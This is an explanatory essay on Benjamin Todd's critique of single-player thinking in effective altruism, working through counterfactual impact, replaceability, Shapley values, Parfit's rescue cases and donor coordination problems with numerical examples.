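# Single-player versus multiplayer thinking in effective altruism

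## What is single-player thinking, and why did Todd come to reject it?

Effective altruists try to use evidence and reasoning to find out what helps others most, and then do it. In 2018 Benjamin Todd wrote *Doing good together*, a long essay about a mistake he thought they were especially likely to make, which was to look for the best thing to do while treating everyone else's behaviour as fixed. He called this single-player thinking. Todd wrote the essay for 80,000 Hours, an effective altruist organisation that advises people who want to do good with their careers. He had founded it in 2011 with William MacAskill, an Oxford philosopher, and went on to run it. 80,000 Hours had done a good deal to encourage single-player thinking.

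### Where the habit came from

A few ideas that effective altruists often use lead naturally to single-player thinking. One is counterfactual impact, the difference between what happens if you act and what would have happened if you had not. 80,000 Hours' *‘Replaceability’ isn’t as important as you might think (or we’ve suggested)* (2015) repeats the stock example of a surgeon who performs a hundred life-saving operations. If she had turned the post down, someone else would probably have taken it, so her counterfactual impact is smaller than the good she does directly. Her replaceability is the degree to which someone else would have done the same job without her.

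Thinking at the margin means asking what one more doctor or one more pound would add. In a country with plenty of doctors, an extra one adds little, even if the average doctor does a lot of good.

Together, these ideas can lead to earning to give, which means taking a well-paid job to donate much of the income. The philosopher Amia Srinivasan goes through MacAskill's figures in *Stop the Robot Apocalypse*, her 2015 review of his book *Doing Good Better* for the London Review of Books. A doctor in the developing world might save the equivalent of 300 lives over a forty-year career, but whoever took the post in her place would save most of them. A financier who gave $50,000 a year for forty years to the Against Malaria Foundation, which provides insecticide-treated bed nets, could expect to save around 580 lives at $3,400 each, and nobody else would have saved those.

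This comparison subtracts what the replacement doctor would have achieved in the post but leaves out what she does if she doesn't get it. The omission hardly matters if she takes an ordinary job, but it could matter a lot if she is another effective altruist with a good second choice. The comparison similarly assumes that other donors to the foundation give the same amount whether or not the financier donates her $50,000.

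### The $100,000 gap

80,000 Hours defines the single-player approach as working out which action is best at the margin by your own goals, assuming that everyone else's actions stay constant. Multiplayer thinking means taking into account how others will respond and what the group could achieve by coordinating.

Todd gives the example of the Global Priorities Institute, a research institute in Oxford, with a funding gap of $100,000. A single-player donor reasons that each dollar up to that limit will do about as much good as the institute's average dollar. But other people also want the institute funded. If she doesn't give, they will probably fill the gap, at least over time, so her gift achieves less than she thought.

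A donor who has noticed this can easily go too far and conclude that her gift achieves nothing, since the institute would have got the money anyway. Todd thinks this is also wrong, because when she fills the gap, the donors who would have filled it can give their money to something else, and the institute's leaders save the time they would have spent fundraising. Suppose that others would eventually have given $80,000 of the $100,000. Then the gift adds $20,000 to the institute's budget in the long run, and $80,000 to whatever those donors choose next. A donor who concludes that her gift achieves nothing has allowed for the other donors' response, but not for what they do with the money they keep. In a footnote, Todd adds that a long wait before others step in would be a real loss in itself.

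Misjudged impact is one of three problems that Todd attributes to single-player thinking, and he gives more weight to missed trades. A donor who knows charity A well and a donor who knows charity B well can share what they know, and both will give better, but neither will think of it if each treats the other's actions as fixed. The third problem is coordination failure, where each person does what looks best individually and everyone ends up worse off, as in the prisoner's dilemma.

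The single-player method does give the right answer when other people don't respond to your actions, either because the actions are too small to affect them or because they don't care what you do. Todd imagines a field in which all the other donors give out of emotional connection. Their donations won't change with yours, so you can work out where their money will go and give to the best opportunity that still lacks funds.

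Todd's objection is therefore narrower than it may sound. He keeps marginal reasoning but asks people "to be careful to define the right margin". Any estimate of counterfactual impact compares two futures, one where you act and one where you don't, and other people may behave differently in each. Someone using single-player reasoning assumes they behave the same in both. On this view, a properly worked out counterfactual is already multiplayer because it includes how other people respond.

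This account fits coordination failures less well. Two people can each predict the other perfectly, choose the best reply, and still reach an outcome they both regret. To avoid this, they need agreements, reputations or shared goals, not better forecasts, and Todd spends much of the essay on these tools.

### From replaceability to coordination

80,000 Hours began to back away from replaceability before it had a name for the larger problem. In 2015 it wrote that when someone turns down a skilled job, the employer often leaves the post empty because it can't find a suitable substitute. It also complained that people misused the replaceability argument to ignore the direct harm a job might do. Srinivasan noticed the retreat that year and mentioned one of the economic reasons for it, that going into banking may increase the number of bankers and not just change who they are. These factual corrections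 lowered the estimate of how replaceable people are but didn't change the method.

The method changed with 80,000 Hours' 2016 post *The value of coordination*, which contrasted a "single player" approach with a "multiplayer" one. According to the post, the single-player approach had worked pretty well in the early days of effective altruism but was breaking down now that the community had thousands of members who adjusted to one another. The post gave tentative answers to five questions: where to give, where to work, who should earn to give, whether to take a job for what you would learn, and how to share credit. It already made clear that the problem was "bad analysis of the counterfactuals", and that nobody was proposing to stop caring about counterfactuals. A notice on the post now directs readers to the longer essay.

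A year later Todd apologised in a talk to effective altruists, *How Can We Best Work Together As a Community?* (Todd, 2017). He said the simple analysis of replaceability had led a lot of people to think they should earn to give instead of doing direct work, that is, working on a problem themselves. He thought this was wrong, said it was "partly our fault for talking loosely" about the idea in the early days of 80,000 Hours, and now wanted to "stamp it out". He argued that charities often hire nobody if you decline a job, and that if they would have hired somebody else, your acceptance frees that person for other work. He did not estimate how many careers the loose talk had affected.

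The essay followed on 21 September 2018, and 80,000 Hours has revised it since. In the original, *Doing good together*, Todd (2018) described a different organisation, the Future of Humanity Institute, as having the $100,000 gap, but the reasoning was the same. The current text also uses the name Coefficient Giving for a grant-maker that had a different name in 2018, and it includes a bracketed note that Todd first wrote the warning that a scandal could badly damage the community's reputation in 2017.

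### Individuals and groups

Some of the pressure to rethink had come from outside effective altruism. In her review, Srinivasan called it "profoundly individualistic". She wrote that its calculations assume everyone else will carry on as usual, so one takes the world as given and makes small, careful interventions in it. She also objected that effective altruists treat the individual as "the proper object of moral theorising" when they could have started from the community, the class or the state. She thought this spared them the work of understanding how the world got into its present mess.

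Her remark about business as usual is almost the same as Todd's complaint, but her remark about the proper object of moral theory goes much further. One can accept either remark without the other.

Jeff McMahan (2016), in *Philosophical Critiques of Effective Altruism*, accepted neither as an objection. He saw nothing wrong with choosing in the light of "what others will in fact do", since each person has to. "I am neither a community nor a state," he wrote. He can determine only his own actions, though he can use them to try to change his state's institutions. McMahan also recalled an older dispute about a case where the single-player assumption is accurate. The philosopher Peter Unger had told affluent readers to give away most of their money, and Martha Nussbaum asked what the world would look like if everyone did. Unger replied, in a response McMahan helped to write, that he had addressed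 the individual reader in the world as it is, where most affluent people would go on giving next to nothing.

But "what others will in fact do" can mean either what they will do regardless of your choice or what they will do given your choice. McMahan's point holds on both readings, but it supports treating other people's behaviour as fixed only when that behaviour doesn't depend on yours.

Todd quoted both philosophers in the 2017 talk and took a position between them. He thought McMahan was "absolutely right" that individuals control only their own actions. But he also found some truth in Srinivasan's criticism, because people who keep asking which individual action has the most impact may be biased against the less visible impact of helping others do more. This was a modest concession, since Srinivasan wanted effective altruists to think about debt, exploitation and the workings of power,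 and Todd took from her a warning about method. In a 2016 post, 80,000 Hours had already argued that single-player reasoners can account for systemic change by multiplying the value of the change by how much their own work raises its probability. 80,000 Hours conceded in the same post that this probability becomes very hard to estimate once other people adjust to what you do.

In *Doing good together*, a November 2017 talk that shares its main title with Todd's essay, the Oxford philosopher Hilary Greaves distinguishes two claims. She rejects collectivism, which holds that on some problems a group makes a difference although no individual does, so anyone who reasons only about individuals will miss the case for acting. She accepts coordination, the claim that individuals should consider working with like-minded people, for example to organise a political campaign, as well as actions they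 can assess "with the blinkers on".

Greaves argues against collectivism with an example about buying chicken. A supermarket orders 25 more chickens from the slaughterhouse each time it sells 25. On a given day 578 people buy one chicken each, though no shopper knows the total. Most purchases change nothing, but each shopper has a 1 in 25 chance of triggering an order for 25 chickens. The expected harm of a purchase is therefore one dead chicken, the same as if the shopper had ordered it directly from the farm. Greaves thinks that someone deciding whether to join the 1963 March on Washington was in a similar position. Bigger marches get more attention, and nobody knows at what sizes the attention jumps, so one more marcher raises the expected impact. To be certain of making no difference, an individual would have to know both those sizes and how many others will turn up.

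She also sets McMahan's reply aside for this reason. She has some sympathy with it, but it doesn't challenge the claim that focusing on individuals would keep people from seeing the case for political change, and she thinks that claim is false.

Todd's argument needs only the coordination claim, so it doesn't require believing that the group is an agent over and above its members. Some of his language leans towards collectivism, as when 80,000 Hours recommends viewing the community "more like a single entity" and working out its ideal allocation of people. But the last step is to ask what you can do, as an individual, to move the community towards that allocation, so the ideal allocation is a way to find your own best action.

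The hardest case for this position is a two-person game that the philosopher Alexander Dietz has used to criticize effective altruism, and that Antonin Broi examines in *Effective Altruism and Systemic Change*. Alice and Bob each choose A or B. The outcome is worth 2 if both choose A, 1 if both choose B, and nothing if they choose differently. Suppose both choose B. Neither can improve the outcome by switching alone, so each has done the most good possible given the other's choice, yet together they have achieved half of what they could have. Dietz concludes that effective altruists need collective obligations as well as individual ones.

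Broi doubts it, because if Alice has good reason to expect Bob to choose A, she already has an individual reason to choose A herself, and if she doesn't, an obligation to think as a team won't help her. He admits that the underlying dispute in decision theory is unresolved, but in real life people can talk first, and an individual can choose to talk because of the expected results. 80,000 Hours made much the same point in 2016 about the stag hunt, a game in which two hunters can catch a stag only by working together but can each catch rabbits alone. Hunters who can communicate will go for the stag, so the main danger is that neither knows a stag is there. This seems a good enough answer for Todd's purposes, since he is writing about a community whose members talk to each other constantly.

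### When benefits come in lumps

Another objection to marginal reasoning is easy to confuse with Todd's. Côté and Steuwer (2022), in *Better vaguely right than precisely wrong in effective altruism*, criticise how charity evaluators estimate what the next dollar will do. An evaluator divides a programme's past benefits by its past costs, or compares the latest change in benefits with the latest change in costs, then predicts that the next dollar will do about as well as the last until the charity has no room for more funding. Côté and Steuwer call this "myopic marginalism". It assumes that benefits vary continuously with the size of the intervention, so that a tiny increase in funding cannot produce a huge jump in benefit.

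They think the premise is true for bed nets but false for attempts to end an oppressive custom. Footbinding in China lasted a thousand years and ended within a generation, once a large enough minority had given it up. While nearly everyone conforms, those who stop suffer heavily and change little. Let n be the number of people who must stop before the rest follow. Persuading each of the first n − 1 does no good on balance, and even some harm to the person persuaded, while persuading the nth brings the whole benefit. An evaluator who looked at past returns just before that point would see nothing worth funding.

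None of this depends on how other donors respond. A donor who pays for the entire campaign has no other donors to displace or free up, but she still can't infer the value of her next dollar from the value of her last. Conversely, if the research institute turned every $10,000 into one equally good paper, the premise about scale would hold perfectly, but a donor to the $100,000 gap could still misjudge her gift by forgetting the other donors. People do respond to one another in the footbinding case, but they are the people who live under the custom, not other donors. For the donor, their reactions are part of how money turns into results.

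Côté and Steuwer point out that assessing the impact of various coalitions of donors, instead of one donor, doesn't solve the problem either when nobody knows where n lies. But if the size of the lump is known, as with the fixed cost of building a water treatment plant, an evaluator can include it in the calculation.

Greaves's chicken example is an answer in principle, because a choice still has an expected value when the threshold is unknown. But her shopper knows that a step comes with every 25th purchase, while a campaigner against a custom may have hardly any comparable cases from which to estimate n. In support of the marginalist, Broi adds that a sudden jump in actual results need not mean a jump in expected results. A donor who is unsure where the threshold lies may see only a gradual rise in the chance of crossing it, so expected returns might be smooth. Past returns would still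 be a poor guide to how high expected returns are. Côté and Steuwer conclude that donors may reasonably support either kind of charity.

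## If someone else would do the job anyway, is it still worth taking?

Often it is, because the person who would have done the job then does something else. In Todd's formula, the impact of taking a job is the job's value, minus the value that would have come about without you, plus the value of freed-up resources, which here means the other candidate's work elsewhere.

### Amy and Bob

Suppose Amy is offered a job worth 100 units of good. If she turns it down, there is an 80% chance that Bob will take it and do it equally well. If she accepts, Bob will do other work worth 60. Someone who ignores counterfactuals credits Amy with 100. A single-player thinker subtracts the 80 that Bob would have produced on average and gets 20. The community answer adds back Bob's other work in the 80% of cases where Amy's acceptance frees him to do it, which gives 20 + 0.8 × 60 = 68.

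The difference matters if Amy's second choice is worth, say, 50. On the single-player figure, she should turn the job down. But she and Bob together produce 160 if she takes it, compared with an average of 142 if she doesn't: her 50, plus 80 for the chance that Bob takes the job, plus 12 for the chance that he does his other work instead.

If Bob's other work is worthless, the last term disappears and Amy's impact falls back to 20. 80,000 Hours accepts that she can ignore him in that case. There are also cases in between, because Amy judges Bob's other work by her own values. If she thinks it is worth only 30, her impact is 44.

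The more likely Bob was to take the job, the more Amy subtracts and the more she adds back, so the two corrections partly cancel. If he was certain to take it, her impact is the value of his other work, and she should accept if his second choice is better than hers. So the fact that someone else would take a job is not a reason to decline it until you know what that person would do otherwise.

To be conservative, 80,000 Hours leaves out freed-up resources when it measures its own impact. When it counts the people it has persuaded to join Giving What We Can, whose members pledge to give away a tenth of their income, it excludes anyone another group would have persuaded otherwise. It doesn't add what that group did with the time saved.

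In real hiring, the effects usually reach more people than Bob. In its 2016 post, 80,000 Hours described recruiting a researcher the summer before. Several candidates didn't join because they worried about being replaceable. The job went to Rob Wiblin, who was probably better than any of them, so by single-player reasoning they were right to stay away. But Wiblin had been running the Centre for Effective Altruism. His colleague Seb began spending half his time on Wiblin's old role, which left him less time for the Global Priorities Project, so it had to look for a new executive director. If one of the other candidates had taken the job, two organisations would have avoided a disruptive change of leadership.

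80,000 Hours didn't estimate the disruption or how much better Wiblin was, so the story doesn't prove that the others should have joined. But it does show how many effects the 60 in Amy's case can include. If Bob's other work is a job that Carol would have taken, the figure has to include the effects on Carol's work and on that of whoever she displaces.

### Who should take which job

With two people and two jobs, the question becomes who should go where. 80,000 Hours' *Should you play to your comparative advantage when choosing your career?* works through an example with Carlie and Dave, who would have the following impact in research and outreach:

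| | Research | Outreach |
|---|---|---|
| Carlie | 2 | 7 |
| Dave | 1 | 4 |

If there is room for everyone in both roles, Carlie and Dave should both do outreach and produce 11 units. Now suppose each role has only one useful post, so a second person in it adds nothing. With Carlie in outreach and Dave in research, they produce 7 + 1 = 8. With the roles swapped, they produce 4 + 2 = 6. So Dave should do research, even though he is better at outreach than at research and Carlie is the better researcher, because moving from outreach to research lowers his output by 3 units and would lower hers by 5.

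80,000 Hours calls research Dave's comparative advantage, but economists use the term somewhat differently. In trade theory, comparative advantage depends on ratios. Dave is 50% as productive as Carlie in research and 57% as productive in outreach, so his comparative advantage would be outreach. Here the differences in output matter instead, because the results of the two jobs are added together. If each job were useless without the other, the results would have to be multiplied, and Dave should do outreach. With him in outreach and Carlie in research, the product is 4 × 2 = 8, compared with 7 × 1 = 7 the other way round. 80,000 Hours covers multiplication in an appendix, but it lowers Dave's outreach figure to 3 there, so he still belongs in research. Dave's best job therefore depends on how the results of the two jobs combine, as well as on how he compares with Carlie.

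In a second example, the jobs depend on each other. A community has 30 people like Carlie and 30 like Dave, and each direct worker costs $2. A Carlie can produce 3 units in direct work or donate $4 by earning to give. A Dave can produce 1 unit or donate $2. If all the Daves earn to give, their $60 pays for all the Carlies to do direct work, and the community produces 90 units. If 20 Carlies earn to give instead, their $80 pays for the other 10 Carlies and all 30 Daves, who produce 60 units. So the Daves should earn to give, even though each Carlie could donate twice as much.

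80,000 Hours thinks these situations are most likely when extra people in a role bring diminishing returns (or the roles complement one another), colleagues respond at least partly to what you do, and the community's skills are a poor match for its needs. For example, if half the posts are in research and half in operations, but 70% of members are best suited to research, some of them may do more good in operations.

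The second condition can reverse the advice. If Dave will do outreach regardless, Carlie adds 2 by doing research and nothing by joining him. She should therefore do research, even though this leaves both of them in the wrong job.

Todd faced a simple version of this choice in the early days of 80,000 Hours, when he and a colleague called Matt each considered either running it or earning to give to fund it. They judged that Todd would run it better and that Matt could earn more, so Todd became chief executive and Matt earned to give. By single-player reasoning, earning to give might have been Todd's best option too. Comparative advantage was only part of the decision, because they also cared about enjoying their jobs and building useful skills. The comparison was also unusually easy because they knew each other and both jobs, whereas most applicants know much less about their rivals.

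### Spending $12 to raise $10

A donor who funds several organisations has the related problem of deciding how much of a joint result to credit to each. In *Triple counting impact in EA*, Joey Savoie (2018) compared the way effective altruists count impact with the World Health Organization's (WHO) estimates of deaths in the 1990s. Different groups within the WHO used different methods, and between them counted some deaths two or three times.

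Todd's example involves GiveWell, which researches charities, and The Life You Can Save, which promotes them. Suppose each spends $6, together they raise $10 in donations, and neither could have raised anything without the other. GiveWell can argue that its $6 produced $10, because there would have been no donations without its research. The Life You Can Save can argue the same about its outreach, so donors who accept both arguments spend $12 to raise $10.

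Neither group has made a mistake about its counterfactual impact. Halstead (2018), in *The counterfactual impact of agents acting in concert*, considers four organisations that are each necessary for a benefit x. Each has a counterfactual impact of x, and so do the four together, because removing any one of them loses the whole benefit and removing all four loses no more than that.

Problems arise when donors fund each group on the assumption that the other will go ahead regardless. That assumption is correct if GiveWell has already done the research. Its costs are then sunk, and a donor should be willing to pay up to $10 for the outreach. But if nobody has paid for either, funding both loses $2, funding one alone loses $6, and funding neither loses nothing. Once both have backers, no donor can improve things by pulling out alone, even though funding neither would have been better.

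Todd's solution is for donors to assess linked groups together. They add up both groups' expected impact and costs, and fund the pair only if the total impact is larger than the total cost. He says GiveWell has usually done this, for example by including every group's costs when it estimates the cost-effectiveness of malaria nets.

The remedy can also hide good opportunities. Sempere's *Shapley values* gives an example in which the Against Malaria Foundation commits $1 million to nets, which leads the Gates Foundation to add $400,000 that it would otherwise have spent on something half as valuable. Assessed together, they spend $1.4 million and provide $1.4 million worth of nets. But the Against Malaria Foundation achieves $1.2 million worth of good with its own $1 million, because it also moves the Gates Foundation's money to a better use. The joint assessment leaves out this extra $200,000,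 which would matter to a donor deciding whether to support the Against Malaria Foundation.

Todd doubts that donors overpay very often, since many organisations claim only part of their impact. 80,000 Hours, for example, usually assumes that the people it advises would have changed career anyway, one to three years later. The opposite mistake is also possible. If two groups would each have done the outreach had the other not, each has a counterfactual impact of zero, so neither gets any credit.

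Assessing the groups together doesn't settle how to divide the money between them. An equal split ignores differences in what they contributed. It also depends on what counts as a group: if The Life You Can Save split into two teams, both necessary, its share would rise from $5 to $6.67. Dividing by bargaining power favours organisations that already have money, and dividing by costs rewards waste. 80,000 Hours had suggested in 2016 that credit be divided by skill, so that someone who persuades ten people to take a pledge gets twice the credit of someone who persuades five, even if each could have persuaded some of the other's recruits. In his essay, Todd also resorts to judgement, and he mentions Shapley values as an alternative without evaluating them.

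### Shapley values

Sempere thought effective altruists should maximise their Shapley value instead of their counterfactual impact. A participant's Shapley value, a concept from game theory, is the average amount they add when they join, taken over every order in which the participants could join. With GiveWell and The Life You Can Save, whoever joins first adds nothing and whoever joins second adds $10, so each gets $5. Each spends $6, so neither looks worth funding, which is right because together they spend $12 to produce $10.

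Shapley values always add up to the total value produced, and participants who contribute equally get equal shares. Newton and Leibniz each have a counterfactual impact of zero on the invention of calculus, since either would have invented it without the other, but each has a Shapley value of half the total.

In Sempere's main example, two donors have $1,000 each. Project P costs $2,000 and produces 15 units of value. Projects Q and R cost $1,000 each and produce 10 units each. If both donors give to P, each has a counterfactual impact of 15, because P needs both donations. If one gives to Q and the other to R, each has a counterfactual impact of only 10, but the total value is 20 instead of 15. Sempere concludes that donors who maximise counterfactual impact will choose P, while donors who compare Shapley values will choose Q and R, where each donor's Shapley value is 10 rather than 7.5.

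The first half of this doesn't follow. If Alice is giving to Q and Bob to R, and Alice moves her money to P, P is only half funded and the total drops from 20 to 10. If both are giving to P and Alice moves to Q, the total drops from 15 to 10. In either case, neither donor can do better by moving alone. Counterfactual reasoning therefore won't lead the donors to switch to P, but it may keep them there if they start there. Donors who start at P are in the same position as the two players in Dietz's game, and they could get out by talking to each other.

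The second half fails if Bob has already committed his money irrevocably to P. Alice's Shapley share of P is still 7.5, less than the 10 she would get from Q, so she picks Q and the world gets 10 instead of 15.

*Shapley Values II* (Sempere, 2020) quotes a comment in which the philosopher Toby Ord made this objection. Ord thought Shapley values suit people who are making a decision together. Once someone has committed, he argued, Alice should treat that person's choice as part of her surroundings and apply Shapley values only to decisions that are "still 'live'". He added that if Bob hasn't given yet but is sure to support P for family reasons, Bob's decision isn't live either.

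Jobs raise the same problem. In another of Sempere's examples, an organisation has a post worth 100 and three equally good applicants with nothing else to do. The organisation's Shapley value is 75 and each applicant's is 8.33. Suppose one applicant could instead do other work worth 5. If she compares that 5 with the 8.33, she will take the post, and the 5 will be lost even though either of the others would have filled the post just as well. Todd's formula correctly puts her impact in the post at 100 − 100 + 0 = 0, which is less than the 5 from her other work.

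Sempere replied that the real disagreement was about decision theory. Ord seemed to judge an act by what it causes, while Sempere preferred theories that also consider how others might predict your choice. If Alice always completes what other people have started, Bob can commit early to a charity he loves and draw her money away from better ones. This gives Alice a reason to be hard to exploit, but it doesn't justify the figure of 7.5. She can refuse to bail out people who commit in order to manipulate her, and if Bob committed innocently, giving to Q wastes 5.

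### Parfit's rescue missions

Ord had also pointed to Derek Parfit. In the chapter "Five Mistakes in Moral Mathematics" of *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit (1984) says the first mistake is to think that each person who helps to produce a benefit has produced a share of it. In his example, rising water has trapped a hundred miners, and four people standing on a platform can lift them out. Four others are ready to do this, and you could either join them or save ten people elsewhere on your own. On the share view, joining them is better, because your share of the rescue would be twenty lives rather than ten. But the other four will save the miners without you, so if you join them, ten people die needlessly.

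In the second case, you and three others are the only people who can help, and all hundred will die if you don't join. You could instead save fifty other people by yourself. Joining saves fifty more lives than going elsewhere. Going elsewhere looks better only if you count just your share of the joint rescue, which is twenty-five lives. Parfit concludes that you should do whatever leads to the most lives being saved, even when other people's acts are also part of the cause.

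Sempere answers that Shapley values pass both tests if you include what you could do alone. In the first case, your Shapley value is 28 if you save the ten and 26 if you join the others. In the second, it is 62.5 if you join and 50 if you don't. The right choice has the higher value in both cases. But the only number in each calculation that depends on your choice is the total saved when everyone has acted. With n people involved, your Shapley value changes by 1/n of the change in that total. That is 10/5 = 2 in the first case and 50/4 = 12.5 in the second. Used in this way, the Shapley value is always higher for the act that saves the most lives, so it gives the same answer as Parfit's rule. It also gives the right answer for Alice, who gets 12.5 for completing P and 10 for Q when her outside option is included.

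Shapley values add nothing to the choice if applied carefully, and mislead if treated as shares of a project. David Manheim publicly came to a similar view. In *Cooperative or Competitive Altruism, and Antisocial Counterfactuals* (2023), he at first called them "indisputably correct" for cooperation and discussed three teams developing Covid vaccines, each with a 50% chance of success. A commenter supposed that a vaccine is worth 8 and each attempt costs 2, so that one or two teams produce a net 2 on average, but three produce only 1. Yet with three possible teams, each has a Shapley value of a third, and so has a reason to take part if the alternative is doing nothing. Manheim conceded that Shapley values were "the wrong tool" here and revised the post. He still complained that telling people to model counterfactuals better just means telling them to "get the correct answer".

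Dividing credit can still be useful for other purposes, such as rewarding people. The philosopher Leif Wenar objected to the claim that a donor saves a child's life by paying for a bed net, because the net's developers and the child's mother also played a part. *Everyone's Making This Obvious Mistake All The Time* (2026), a blog post, argues that he makes Parfit's first mistake. One reader replied that Wenar was talking about credit, whereas Parfit's rule is about what to do. That seems right, and one can accept Wenar's point and still buy the net.

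Even for assigning credit, though, Shapley values don't solve Todd's two-team problem. Sempere admits that groups can often raise their combined share by splitting up. He also points out that someone who only tells a friend about a project gets as much credit as someone who tells her and then does half the work, if the project needed both friends.

The blog post also claims that every apparent counterexample to counterfactual reasoning disappears once you count other people's responses. Suppose each of the four rescuers in Parfit's second case could save fifty people alone, for a total of two hundred, or they could save a hundred together. According to the post, if one of them stays away, the others presumably will too, so staying away is the better choice. That works if the others find out in time. But if all four decide at once, each expecting the rest to join, each does best by joining,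 because that saves a hundred people instead of fifty. Their predictions are all correct, but they save a hundred fewer people than they could have.

Parfit saw this difficulty. The second mistake he describes is to consider only the effects of single acts. He argues that people who have done the best act open to them may still not have done what they ought. They should have asked whether they belonged to a group that could have done better, and if they could have persuaded the group to do it, they ought to have done so. So if Alice and Bob are both about to give to P, Alice should ring Bob and suggest Q and R instead. If Bob has already sent his money, she should complete P.

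## How can altruists avoid working against one another?

Alice and Bob can coordinate with a phone call because they want the same thing. Once they have agreed on Q and R, neither has a reason to back out. Donors often face a harder problem, in which each would prefer that the other pay.

### Waiting for someone else to give

Suppose Ruth and Sam each value filling a charity's funding gap at 10. Filling it alone would cost either of them 6, measured by what else the money could do, and splitting it would cost them 3 each. If both wait, they end up splitting it some months later, and the delay makes the result worth 2 less to each.

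| | Sam gives now | Sam waits |
|---|---|---|
| Ruth gives now | 7 each | Ruth 4, Sam 10 |
| Ruth waits | Ruth 10, Sam 4 | 5 each |

Ruth does better by waiting whatever Sam does, and the same is true for Sam. So both wait and get 5, when they could have had 7. This is a prisoner's dilemma, named after a story about two arrested robbers. Each robber gets a better deal by informing, whatever the other does, but they would do better if both kept quiet than if both informed.

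If the delay cost 4 instead of 2, waiting together would leave Ruth and Sam with 3 each, and either would rather pay the whole bill. Each would therefore try to hold out until the other paid.

These numbers leave out the value of freed-up money. If Ruth thinks Sam's second choice is as good as hers, the delay is a pure loss. 80,000 Hours gave the example in 2016 of charities that support effective altruism itself. Once those were fully funded, the next donors would probably give to charities that GiveWell recommended, so a donor who would do the same had little reason to hold out.

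Waiting also rewards bad habits. A charity looks needier if it runs down its reserves, and one that needs $30 may do better by asking for $100. Donors have a reason to praise a charity to one another, hoping someone else will fund it.

Todd suggests two remedies. One is the fair-share rule, under which interested donors split a charity's funding gap in proportion to their total giving that year. In the 2016 example, one donor is giving $200 in total and another $100, and they agree that an organisation should get $100. The first pays about $67 and the second about $33, so each contributes a third of their budget. The rule relies on honesty, since a donor who pretends not to be interested pays nothing. Donors must also know about the same charities and talk to one another.

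Under the threshold rule, the community sets a bar for what is worth funding. A donor who finds a charity clearly above the bar gives until she fills its funding gap, runs out of money, or reaches a cap that keeps the charity from depending on her. She only has to compare each charity with the bar, not with every other charity, and later donors don't have to consider a charity whose gap is already full. 80,000 Hours suggests combining the rules, so that donors specialise in different fields, look for charities above the bar there, and split the gaps with any other interested donors.

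### Trade without a bill

People can also cooperate by trading. In a market trade, people exchange one thing for another, such as help with maths homework for help with Chinese, or money for a house. Each person has to find a partner and check that they got what they were promised. Advice is harder to check than apples, because you can't tell whether it is worth paying for until you have heard it.

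Some groups avoid these problems through indirect trade. Senior members of a profession mentor junior ones, who never return the favor but later mentor the next generation. Everyone gains if this continues, but each person would gain more by accepting help and giving none. The group therefore needs some way to exclude people who do that.

People who share aims can help one another without expecting anything back, either from the person they help or from anyone else. Todd calls this "trade+". He knows of one member of the community who lent another $10,000 to learn software engineering. The borrower repaid the loan and went on to donate much more than would otherwise have been possible. A lender who cares about those donations would have gained even without repayment. The lender doesn't need to check that the favour is returned, but does need to be right about the borrower's aims.

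Todd thinks effective altruists only partly share the same aims. Most of them care about welfare, including that of animals, and give some weight to future generations, but they disagree about how much. So they still need ways to cooperate that work for people with different goals.

### Axelrod's tournaments

In 1980 the political scientist Robert Axelrod ran tournaments to see which strategies do well when players meet repeatedly. Researchers submitted computer programs, which played many rounds of the prisoner's dilemma against one another. The highest total score went to tit for tat, which cooperates in the first round and then copies its opponent's previous move.

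Ruth and Sam's numbers show why this works. Over ten rounds, two donors who play tit for tat get 70 each, while two who always wait get 50 each. When a tit-for-tat donor meets one who always waits, the first gets 4 once and 5 nine times, a total of 49, and the second gets 55. A donor who plays tit for tat never outscores the other donor, but after one game against each kind, that donor has 119, compared with 105 for a donor who always waits. If everyone else always waits, though, always waiting is slightly better.

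Later research found that forgiving a single defection can be better because it prevents endless retaliation, although this does worse against many persistent defectors.

Axelrod drew four lessons: never defect first, answer defection with defection, don't worry about whether your partner does better than you, and be easy to understand. Based on these, Todd advises effective altruists to be more helpful, honest, friendly and willing to compromise than people usually are, and to stop helping those who repeatedly take advantage.

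Todd admits that it is hard to know how well the tournaments represent real life. His case is strengthened by the fact that people talk, whereas the programs couldn't see how an opponent had treated others. Someone who cheats one person may therefore lose the trust of many. But talk also spreads mistakes. If you pass on a bad impression of Bob to Cate, and David then hears it from both of you, he may count one impression as two. Todd therefore suggests giving reasons along with an opinion and being forgiving at first. One option is to double the penalty for each further offence, so that the community withholds help for a month, then two, then four. For serious offences, he would exclude people permanently the first time.

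### Ten against eleven

People who disagree about what is good can still make what the philosopher Toby Ord calls a moral trade, an exchange that each side thinks makes the world better. For example, a vegetarian might donate to a malaria charity if a malaria donor agrees to stop eating meat.

Todd applies the idea to a choice between two projects:

| | Option A | Option B |
|---|---|---|
| Your estimate of the value | 10 | 11 |
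| Others' estimate of the value | 30 | 10 |

You estimate that B is better by 1, and they estimate that A is better by 20. There is plenty of room for a bargain, even if you and they measure value in different units. They only need to find a concession that loses them less than 20 by their standards and gains you more than 1 by yours.

Todd would usually choose A without asking for anything in return. If other careful people think A is much better, you have probably underestimated it, and an error of just over 1 unit would change your answer. Choosing A also builds goodwill and avoids the trouble of negotiating. The goodwill matters only if others notice your choice and tend to return favours. If they don't, the case for A depends on how much you trust their judgement and care about their values.

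Compromise can also prevent what Nick Bostrom and two colleagues call the unilateralist's curse. In their example, scientists working on an HIV vaccine accidentally create an airborne strain of the virus. Most of them think publishing the discovery is too dangerous, but one disagrees. He mentions it at a conference, and it soon becomes widely known.

This can happen even if the scientists share the same values and are all fairly reliable. Suppose publishing would be a mistake, and each of five scientists independently has a 10% chance of thinking otherwise. If any one of them can publish, the chance that somebody does is 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41%, and the person who acts alone is likely to be the one who has misjudged the most. If publishing requires a majority vote, the chance falls below 1%.

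Todd recommends following the median view on risky actions, and avoiding anything that many others think harmful unless you have very strong reasons. This advice will sometimes stop a person who is right when everyone else is wrong. It makes the most sense when the harm would be hard to undo, because a group that decides against publishing something, for example, can still publish it later if it changes its mind.

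### What belongs to everyone

Todd uses the term community capital for a community's capacity to do good in the future. His rough formula is:

Community capital = (sum of individual career capital) × (coordination ability)

Career capital means a person's skills, connections and credentials. Coordination ability has no obvious unit, but because it multiplies the other factors, a decline in it can offset the gains from recruitment. If a community recruits 20% more people of average ability and coordination gets 10% worse, its capital grows by only 8%. If coordination gets 20% worse, its capital shrinks by 4%.

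Much of what helps a community coordinate is a public good, which benefits every member whether or not they helped provide it, so each member is tempted to leave it to others. A fundraiser who exaggerates gets the whole donation but shares the resulting loss of trust with everyone else. Todd thinks that when the stakes are high, people should volunteer important negative information, even though keeping quiet wouldn't normally count as lying.

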